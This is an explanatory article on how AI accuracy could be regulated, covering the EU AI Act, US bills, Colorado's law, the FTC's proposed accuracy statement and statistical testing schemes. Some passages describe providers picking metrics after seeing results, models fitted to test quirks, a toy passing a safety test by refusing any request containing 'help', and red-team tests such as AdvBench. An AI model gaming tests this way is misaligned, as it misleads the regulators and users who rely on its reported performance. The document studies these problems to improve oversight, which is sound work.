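EU product laws usually state a goal and leave the details to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to have complied with the law, but it may comply another way. In January 2026, the European standards bodies were still drafting the standard for Article 15, prEN 18229-2, which covers accuracy and robustness. It should explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that it will settle how much error is acceptable, because standards bodies usually avoid value judgments and experts don't agree on error rates for so many uses.

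The Commission's instructions to those bodies define accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, not the statistical measure of the same name. A provider therefore can't assume that a high percentage of right answers is enough.

The original law would have applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to products a year later. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for products. Providers that break the rules will then risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most providers can assess their own compliance, but some systems need a check by an independent body approved by a national government.

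### Choosing a metric for a skin cancer tool

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough, using the example of software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One such app has advertised "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could get a similar score by reporting that nobody has it.

Take three invented tools, each tested on the same 10,000 people, 20 of whom have melanoma. Precision is the share of the tool's alarms that are correct:

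| | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A (always answers "no melanoma") | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | – |
| Tool B | 12 | 40 | 99.5% | 60% | 23% |
| Tool C | 19 | 500 | 95.0% | 95% | 4% |

Ranking the tools by accuracy puts the useless one first and the most sensitive one last, because accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. A provider could instead treat each missed melanoma as being as bad as *U* false alarms. Tool A then has the lowest total harm if *U* is below about 3, Tool B if it is between 3 and 66, and Tool C if it is above 66. Most people would probably put *U* well above 3, but it is much harder to say whether it is above 66. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some people would reject the whole calculation because it weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

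The Act requires the provider to justify its metrics in its technical documentation, but it doesn't prescribe any.

### Balancing several metrics

If a provider reports both sensitivity and precision, it has to decide how to weigh them. One common solution is the F-score, which combines them into a single number:

> F = (1 + β²) × precision × sensitivity / (β² × precision + sensitivity)

A higher β gives more weight to sensitivity. At the usual setting of 1, Tool B scores 0.33 and Tool C scores 0.07. Tool C doesn't overtake Tool B until β is above about 6.1. In this test, a β that high means counting a missed melanoma as at least 66 false alarms, but an auditor would need to do some work to discover that. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see this as the problem with combined scores and recommend reporting each metric separately. The provider then has to set a minimum for each metric, which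 is still a value judgment, but one that other people can see.

### Measuring performance

Tool C's sensitivity of 95% is based on 20 patients, so its confidence interval runs from about 76% to 99%. Providers often estimate such intervals by bootstrapping, or drawing many new test sets at random from the existing data and measuring how much the score varies. Bootstrapping can't make up for people missing from the data.

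A provider can also divide the data so that the test set has the right proportions by sex, age, skin tone and other characteristics. But two sexes, four age bands and three skin-tone groups make 24 combinations, and this test has only 20 melanomas. Providers therefore often match each characteristic separately, so the test may include enough women and enough dark-skinned people but hardly any dark-skinned women. The Act requires documentation of accuracy for specific groups, but a provider that reports sex and skin tone separately could miss seriously poor accuracy for people of a particular sex and skin tone.

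Another problem arises when photographs of the same patient appear in both the training and test data, because the tool may then do better on the test than it would with new patients. Keeping each patient's photographs in the same set prevents this but makes it harder to balance the test set for camera type or case difficulty.

### Setting the minimum

The last choice is how good the scores have to be. If a provider compares the tool with doctors, it must choose between the average doctor and the best one, and decide whether the tool has to do better on every metric. The required level also depends on the tool's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a tool that replaces a dermatologist's annual check of high-risk patients should do better than dermatologists. A lower level may be enough for a tool that only gives family doctors extra help.

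The provider must also decide whether the score itself or the lower end of its interval has to reach the minimum. If the minimum sensitivity were 90%, Tool C's score would meet it, but the lower end of its interval would not. The FDA's recent draft guidance on AI devices generally favors the lower end, while the AI Act doesn't specify which to use.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" for the Act. That is convincing for a law that covers exam grading, credit and MRI scanners, but a single task could still have its own threshold. The FDA agreed on numerical goals for software that screens for one eye disease, and an EU standard could set similar goals for melanoma.

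But the open wording lets a provider make all four choices after seeing its results. It can then pick the metric, test set and minimum that favor its product, and write a reasonable-sounding justification for each. Regulators could largely prevent this by requiring providers to record their choices before the test, as the FDA's draft recommends. The standard could include such a rule without setting an error rate.

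### Uncertainty estimates as a way to comply

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024), in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, propose that AI models should also estimate the uncertainty of each output. One method is to train several copies of a model, typically five, from different random starting points and compare their answers. Suppose the copies give these probabilities that a mole is cancerous:

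| | Five answers | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mole | 28%, 29%, 30%, 31%, 32% | 30% | 1.4 points |
| Second mole | 5%, 10%, 15%, 50%, 70% | 30% | 25 points |

A combined figure of 30% would hide the copies' disagreement about the second mole. A doctor who saw the spread would know to examine that patient more carefully.

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova argue that such estimates could help a provider meet seven of the Act's articles. Wrong answers are a foreseeable risk under Article 9, and low confidence can help identify them. Some methods separate uncertainty about the data, which can reveal ambiguous or wrong labels, from uncertainty about the model, which can reveal gaps in the training data. Both matter for the data rules in Article 10. Providers could document the method under Article 11 and log each output's confidence under Article 12. Deployers could use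 the figures to interpret outputs (Article 13) and decide when to intervene (Article 14). To help meet Article 15, a system could refuse to answer when its confidence is too low.

These benefits depend on the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova acknowledge that a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, especially for inputs unlike its training data, and that uncertainty estimates don't remove bias.

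Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova stress the extra computation that the proposal would require. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the provider of such a model has extra duties to test it and reduce its risks. A model that took 3 × 10^24 operations to train is well below that threshold. Training five copies would take 1.5 × 10^25, so a provider that followed the proposal could face heavier regulation because it had improved its model's estimates of uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova ask whether regulators should exclude the extra computation from the count.

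The dilemma is real but probably narrow. With five copies, it affects only models that would otherwise have taken between 2 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations to train, because smaller ones stay below the threshold and larger ones already exceed it. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, randomly switches off parts of a single model and runs it 10 to 50 times on the same question. Each answer then takes more computation, but the method adds little to training, which the threshold measures. Some single-model methods need only about 10% more computation, though they work for fewer kinds of task. The cost of running a model many times is likely to discourage more providers than the legal threshold does.

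### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a 2026 article by the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

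The FRONTIER Act relies most on disclosure and audit. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It deals with catastrophic risks, not everyday errors. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, describe duties in the July version that increase with the size of the developer:

| Developer | What it must disclose | Who checks its safety practices |
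|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | A public report on each new frontier model, and reports of critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department | No outside check at this level |
| Large | The same | A competent third party certifies that the developer follows its chosen safety framework |
| Very large | The same | A licensed "independent verification organization" judges whether its practices are adequate |

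In the last two rows, a large developer could choose a weak framework, follow it faithfully and be certified. Only very large developers would have to convince an outsider that the framework itself was good enough.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, and that three of the four kinds of reportable incident don't require harm to anyone. The bill would also create a public register of large developers, so outsiders would know which companies the law covers, unlike with New York's hiring law. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verification industry remained independent of the companies it checks.

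In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions." Other supporters of regulation were less satisfied. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that employees would have no channel for reporting violations. This is a serious gap in a law built on disclosure, because insiders may be the only people who know that a developer has left something out of its reports. As its title suggests, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* questions whether the bill does enough to set up the office that would carry it out.

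The July version would also have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. According to Transformer, Trahan's revised bill would not override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards, so it contains no required performance figure.

The other two proposals give the government a more direct role. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The government would then have to choose the metric, test and minimum for passing, as a provider does in Europe. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would restrict what models can do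 rather than how often they make mistakes.

None of the three is law. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

### Colorado's revised law

States have acted faster. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. The state delayed the law, then replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which was enacted on May 14, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law sets no accuracy threshold and relies mainly on notice and review. Companies must tell people when software plays a material part in an important decision about them, such as one about a job or a loan. If the decision goes against them, people are entitled to an explanation and a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

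Colorado's law does more than require disclosure. *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a post by the law firm Covington on Inside Privacy, explains that AI companies can be liable for discrimination that results from how their customers use a system. That liability has made Colorado the main target of a federal proposal about accuracy.

### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

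The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal consumer protection agency, and Section 5 of its founding act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC already enforces this ban against false accuracy claims. Sayyed (2026) lists several cases, including one against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was 53% accurate in tests on general text. Such cases support any disclosure rule by making it risky for a company to publish a false number.

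On July 1, 2026, the agency proposed something more ambitious. FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) responds to an executive order of December 2025, in which President Trump told the agency to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique, breaks the argument into four steps:

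1. AI companies have led consumers to expect the best output that current technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers rely on this and seldom check what they are told.
3. A company may therefore deceive them if it designs a system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective".
4. Federal law overrides a state law that requires companies to do this.

In its announcement, the FTC (2026) gives Colorado's law as an example, on the theory that fear of liability for discrimination would lead companies to alter their models' answers. Companies could avoid a charge of deception by disclosing this. According to Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which reproduces part of the text, a company would have to make clear, and not just in fine print, that it was prioritizing objectives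 other than those consumers requested or would expect.

The statement is therefore an unusual disclosure rule. Under it, companies are to disclose any purpose that competes with accuracy, but not how often their systems are wrong, and it sets no accuracy figure. A company whose system makes many unintended mistakes faces little risk, because the FTC generally treats hallucinations as a limitation of the technology.

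The statement would show how the FTC intends to apply the law but would not itself be binding. The agency stopped taking comments on July 31, and Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the proposal, *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), lists it as still in consultation.

### The critics

Many of the comments raise the First Amendment. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, point out that the FTC never policed encyclopedias for accuracy, although publishers promised "the sum of human knowledge" and freedom from bias. In 2004 the agency's chairman declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced", because that would have meant evaluating the news itself. Szóka, Jung and Boulton accept that the FTC can act against specific claims it can disprove, such as a publisher's promise in the 1960s that a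 book would prevent most diseases.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) argues that accuracy is a clear concept for a medical tool that sorts cases with known answers, less clear for software that evaluates job applicants, and "incoherent" for a language model as a whole, since most of what people ask has no single correct answer. The last claim goes a little too far. Tests like SimpleQA do measure accuracy on factual questions, and a regulator could require a developer to publish the results. But a score on such a test can't establish whether a summary or a piece of advice was the best possible output, which is what the FTC's theory requires.

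Others object to the draft's attack on state laws. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that obeying a state law isn't deceptive and that only Congress, not an agency's policy statement, can override one. The ACLU (2026) regards the draft as a veiled attempt to override state laws.

R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees with the FTC that conflicting state AI laws are a burden but opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. Sayyed is more supportive of the FTC's draft and thinks it correctly restates several settled principles, including that AI products are not exempt from the ban on deception.

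ZwillGen also disputes the idea that correcting bias makes a model less accurate. Early face recognition systems worked well on white men and worse on other people, and correcting this made them more accurate overall. The firm wants the FTC to keep asking, as it usually does, whether a company has evidence for its claims.

### Would "I don't know" count as a worse output?

Suppose a state required medical chatbots to answer "I don't know" whenever their confidence was below 75%. A chatbot with a 30% chance of being right would then have to withhold its answer. Under the FTC's theory, the company might be deliberately giving users a worse output to comply with state law.

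ZwillGen comes closest to addressing this. Developers have to decide when a model should guess and when it should admit uncertainty, and the firm argues that this choice involves the same kind of "steering" that the draft condemns. In a submission from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Inserra, Huddleston and Londono (*Public Comment re*, 2026) warn that laws like Colorado's would lead companies to add caveats or withhold some outputs. Neither source explains how the FTC's test would apply to a rule that requires abstention, so what follows is inference.

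Whether "I don't know" is worse than a guess depends on how bad an error is. A guess with a 30% chance of being right beats abstaining if only right answers count, but not if a wrong answer loses 3 points. A person asking about a drug dose presumably cares more about avoiding a wrong answer than getting some answer, so for that person abstention serves accuracy. A rule that applied the same confidence level to everyone and aimed only to prevent errors should therefore pass the FTC's test.

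The risk is greater when the system abstains for some other reason. The lender, for example, could equalize its abstention rates between two groups by withholding some fairly clear predictions in one and issuing some doubtful ones in the other. The FTC's draft lists "so-called 'equity'" among the objectives that can suppress accuracy, so a company that sold such a model without explaining how it abstains would be an obvious target. If the company told the lender plainly how the model chose which cases to decline, the lender would have little ground to complain of deception.

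The draft might also lead a cautious legal department to conclude that letting a model guess is safer than having it abstain. The FTC generally excuses a false answer that results from the limits of the technology, but a refusal is always a design choice that someone could question. The FTC could remove this incentive to guess by adding to the final statement that abstaining because of real uncertainty is not a worse output. One of the draft's own sources supports this change. As Szóka and colleagues note, the draft cites OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* as evidence that companies promise reliable systems, but the article mainly argues that models should admit uncertainty more often instead of guessing.

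## Proposals that join a limit to a statement of uncertainty

A rule can limit errors and also specify how sure a tester must be that the product meets the limit. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices does this by comparing the lower end of a confidence interval with the maker's goal. Inspectors of physical goods have worked this way for much longer.

### A margin for measurement error

A factory may have to keep the mercury in its waste water below a legal limit. Nobody can measure mercury perfectly, so a reading just under the limit may come from water that is slightly over it. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), describes a remedy called a guard band. The inspector sets the pass mark below the limit by an amount that depends on how uncertain the measurement is.

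The same method works for an AI tool with a maximum error rate of 5%. If *p* is the measured error rate and *n* the number of test cases, the highest true error rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

> *p* + 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A tool that makes 16 errors in 400 cases has a measured rate of 4%, but its upper bound is about 5.6%, so it fails. A tool that makes 64 errors in 1,600 cases also measures 4%, but its upper bound is about 4.8%, so it passes. (An exact calculation gives bounds of 6.0% and 4.9%, which doesn't change either result.) The gap between the measured rate and the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many cases cut it in half.

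The first tool may be just as good as the second. It fails because its maker hasn't tested it enough, which means that the maker bears the doubt. OIML describes two other decision rules that place the doubt elsewhere. For a test of 400 cases, the three rules work out like this:

| Decision rule | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 3% | If it is 5% | If it is 7% | Who bears the doubt |
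|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance (the measured rate is at most 5%) | 20 | 99% | 56% | 7% | Maker and users share it |
| Guarded acceptance (the upper bound is at most 5%) | 13 | 68% | 6% | 0.1% | The maker |
| Guarded rejection (the tool fails only if the lower bound is above 5%) | 28 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 55% | The users |

Guarded acceptance rejects nearly a third of tools with a true error rate of 3%. More than 99% of these tools would pass a test with 1,600 cases, so the maker of a good tool can make rejection unlikely by paying for a larger test.

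Guarded rejection suits punishments. OIML gives the example of police who measure speed with a radar that has 2% uncertainty. If they want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. By the same logic, a regulator could refuse to approve the tool with 16 errors in 400 cases but would have no grounds for fining a company that already sold it.

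Some inspectors of measuring instruments compromise by using simple acceptance only if the uncertainty of the measurement is no more than a third of the permitted error. A similar condition for the 5% limit would require a test of at least about 680 cases.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a larger sample whenever the confidence interval includes the limit. This is sensible, but as with pulse oximeters, a maker could retest until it passed. Even if a guard band gave a tool exactly at the limit only a 5% chance of passing each test, five attempts would raise its chance of passing at least once to 23%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) avoids this problem by using confidence intervals that remain valid no matter when the tester stops, though this requires a somewhat larger sample.

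### The cost of proving that failures are rare

If a system gets through *n* trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, calculates that a robot with no failures in 20 trials may still fail 13.9% of the time. Lower limits require far more trials:

| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
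|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show that a system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740, and two failures raise it to about 6,300. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To give that system an 80% chance of passing, the regulator would need a test of about 19,400 trials that allowed up to 12 failures.

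In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this arithmetic to tests designed to provoke harmful answers from language models. One public test, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them safely, its rate of harmful answers is probably below 1 in 100, but the result does not show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. For the rarest and worst harms, Kaur thinks regulators should stop asking for larger tests and require other kinds of evidence.

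A more revealing test can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. For a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000, Kaur calculates that one failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary test prompts. But Kaur's percentages are only illustrations, and a tester would have to know the real ones.

A mathematical proof can also replace trials. Suppose a proof covers all but one in a million of the cases a program will handle. To show that the program fails less than once in a billion cases, the tester only has to show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the cases outside the proof. That takes about 3,000 trials instead of 3 billion.

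### A public limit and a statistical certificate

Levy and Perl (2026) say in *Bounding the Black Box* that proofs of this kind are impractical for neural networks with more than a few thousand neurons. They propose a two-stage statistical certificate instead. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some accidents in return for mobility. They want the authority to make the choice openly and before any testing.

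In the second stage, a tester checks the system with two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which don't require access to its inner workings. For a system that recognizes pedestrians, the steps are:

1. Take an image that the system classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare.
2. Record the highest confidence that the system gives to any wrong answer on each copy.
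3. Check whether these figures follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation.
4. Use the curve to estimate how often an alteration would make the system choose a wrong answer.
5. Repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error. The system passes only if the total is within the limit.

The fourth step saves trials because it uses the shape of the curve to estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample. Levy and Perl cite good results on small networks for preventing aircraft collisions, where researchers could calculate the exact failure rates. In another test, the method estimated that a language model's answer would withstand typing errors 94.44% of the time, and the true figure was 94.61%. The difference of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for a 5% limit, but it is more than a million times as large as a failure rate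 of one in a billion.

Levy and Perl use a rate of one in a billion in their main example, an automatic emergency brake. They borrow it from aviation, where a critical function may fail at most once in a billion hours, and divide it among hazards such as glare and a scratched lens. They report no test results for a real brake, and by their own formula such a certificate appears to be out of reach. The margin in the fifth step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for almost any data but very cautious. A margin of one percentage point requires about 15,000 images at 95% confidence. A margin of one in a billion, at the 99% confidence they propose, requires about 2.3 × 10^18, or 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. Aviation doesn't rely on trials alone for its software. Its standard, DO-178, requires developers to document every stage of their work so that others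 can trace it.

The first step has a different weakness. The tester starts with images that the system got right, so a pedestrian the system misses in clear weather never enters the calculation. Because the certificate measures only how stable the right answers are, a regulator would also need an ordinary limit on errors. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random alterations may miss a narrow but dangerous weakness, and that language models' results often don't follow a bell curve.

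Their division of labor is still useful with simpler statistics. If an authority fixed the limit and the conditions first, providers under the EU AI Act could no longer choose them to suit their results. A guard band could then replace RoMA wherever the limit was not too low.

### Making firms bet on their products

A firm usually knows more about its product than the regulator does. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) propose a way to use that knowledge. A firm pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a license from a list. Each license sets how much the firm may earn, up to a cap, based on its test results. The regulator designs the list so that a firm that breaks the requirement can't expect to earn back the fee under any license, while a firm that meets it can expect a profit under at least one.

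For example, suppose the fee is €1 million, and a firm may earn €15 million if its tool makes no more than 13 errors in 400 cases:

| True error rate | Chance of passing | Average revenue | Average result after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 68% | €10.3 million | €9.3 million profit |
| 4% | 27% | €4.0 million | €3.0 million profit |
| 5% | 6% | €0.9 million | €0.1 million loss |
| 7% | 0.1% | Almost nothing | €1.0 million loss |

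A firm that knows its tool is wrong 7% of the time has no reason to apply. In general, a bad tool's chance of passing must not exceed the fee divided by the cap, so a larger cap requires a stricter test or a higher fee. If a firm that passed could earn €1 billion, the fee for the same test would have to be about €62 million.

The scheme assumes that firms know their own error rates and care only about average profit. A small company whose tool has a 3% error rate would still have about a one-in-three chance of losing its fee, a loss that a large competitor could bear more easily.

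Singh and colleagues also prove that a list of licenses can keep out every non-compliant firm and attract every compliant one only if the patterns of test results that break the rule form a credal set. For example, if a rule allows at most 5% errors each for men and women, a result of 1% for men and 6% for women is a forbidden pattern. The forbidden patterns form a credal set if they include the borderline cases and if every random mixture of two forbidden patterns is also forbidden.

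A limit on the average error rate meets this condition, because mixing two tools with error rates above 5% can't produce a rate below 5%. A separate 5% limit for each group doesn't meet it. Suppose one tool has 1% errors for men and 6% for women, and another has the reverse. Both break the rule, but a firm that chooses between them at random, using each half the time, has 3.5% errors for each group, which is allowed. Its average revenue is halfway between what the two tools would earn, so if neither tool can earn back the fee, the mixture can't either. But a single good tool with 3.5% errors for each group produces the same pattern of results, so it would lose money too, and the regulator must either exclude it or let in a bad tool.

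Checklists usually have the same problem because failing any one item breaks the rule. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting a weighted average over the groups instead, or accepting that some compliant firms will stay out.

The theorem is less of an obstacle to group limits than it seems, because its argument applies when a license pays for each result separately, and a regulator can instead base one decision on many results. With 3,000 cases from each group and a guard band for both, the good tool would pass about 99% of the time and the two bad ones would almost never pass. A firm could still pass by alternating between the bad tools, but then men and women would each get a 3.5% error rate, which is what the rule was meant to achieve.

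The researchers ran three experiments, none with real firms. In the first, a firm mixed three forbidden patterns equally. A regulator who compared the mixture with each pattern separately granted the firm a license, but one who also considered mixtures of the patterns refused it.

The second experiment used photographs in which waterbirds usually appear against water, so an ordinary model learns to rely on the background. The researchers trained another model to do well on its worst group of images. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, this model's license reached the cap, and the ordinary model never earned back its fee. But the researchers had built the forbidden set from the ordinary model, mixed with random guesses. The experiment shows that the mechanism can exclude a bad model that the regulator already knows, which is easier than excluding an unfamiliar one.

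The third simulated a limit on unequal treatment of two groups. Firms comfortably within the limit took part, but the measure was imperfect and could discourage firms close to the limit.

### Whether tests predict use

A certificate or license is useful only if a system performs in use roughly as it did in the test. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that nobody can know whether this holds for deep learning, the technology behind most current AI. Gadi Perl co-wrote both this paper and the later certificate proposal.

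They contrast AI with cars and drugs. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 56 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds, because physics predicts smaller forces. Researchers choose patients for drug trials using what they know about biology. There is no such theory for a neural network with billions of learned weights, which may rely on any pattern that happened to work in training.

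Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help" and no safe one does, the toy can pass by refusing any request that contains that word. It might then answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that a test of any size may fail to indicate future behavior.

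That goes too far for a tool used in stable conditions. If the test cases are a random sample of the cases the tool will meet, the guard band calculation is valid however the network works internally. Stanovsky and colleagues reply that developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, which fits the model to the quirks of the test. A regulator could largely prevent this by using new, secret cases for each test.

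But conditions seldom stay the same, as IDx-DR's lower score outside the laboratory showed. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured the effect of such changes on models that locate a person in a mine using a smartphone's magnetic sensor. The usual method, testing on a random part of the original data that was set aside, overstated the models' performance on a scale from 0 to 1 by 0.14 for phones that were not in the training data and by 0.41 for people who were not.

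The objection also applies to disclosure, because a published error rate and its confidence interval come from the same tests. It therefore gives little reason to replace limits with disclosure, but it does support stating the conditions under which either kind of figure holds.

### Testing for change, monitoring and limits on use

One reply is to include likely changes in the test. Platte and colleagues held out whole devices and people from training, and returned to one of the mines 34 months later with a newer phone and a person whose data was not used in training. They judged the models by the weakest 5% of repeated training runs, not the average. Even at that level, the share of correct locations was 0.39, 16.5 times what chance would produce. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a more general method, drawing test cases according to how often each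 condition occurs in use. Both approaches cover only the changes that someone anticipated.

Monitoring after release can catch some of the others. Suppose a tool has a certified failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and new equipment triples the rate. An alarm that goes off at seven failures in 3,000 cases would detect this 79% of the time, and would go off only 3% of the time if the rate had not changed. The Basel backtest for banks' trading losses works similarly. But someone has to find out which answers were wrong, and about nine people would have received wrong answers by the time the regulator had seen all 3,000 cases. For a brake with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, monitoring may come too late, because the first failure could be a fatal accident.

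Levy and Perl would therefore add a monitor that detects conditions outside the certified range and makes the vehicle perform a safe fallback maneuver. This depends on the monitor detecting new situations, which many models do badly. They would also require a new certificate after every significant update. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, each such update would need at least 2,995 new trials.

Regulators can also restrict how people use a system. Raman and colleagues would let regulators ban AI from uses such as healthcare or lending when estimates of the risk are too uncertain. Stanovsky and colleagues would require only a warning label for low-risk uses such as games and spam filters. For high-risk uses, including medical devices, they would require a person to oversee the system and answer for its decisions, however well it had done in tests.

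Human oversight protects people only if the overseer can spot errors, and Stanovsky and colleagues warn that the overseer may become a "rubber stamp". Their rule would also treat a well-tested device like an untested one. For example, a clinician would have to review each of IDx-DR's results, which would defeat the software's purpose.
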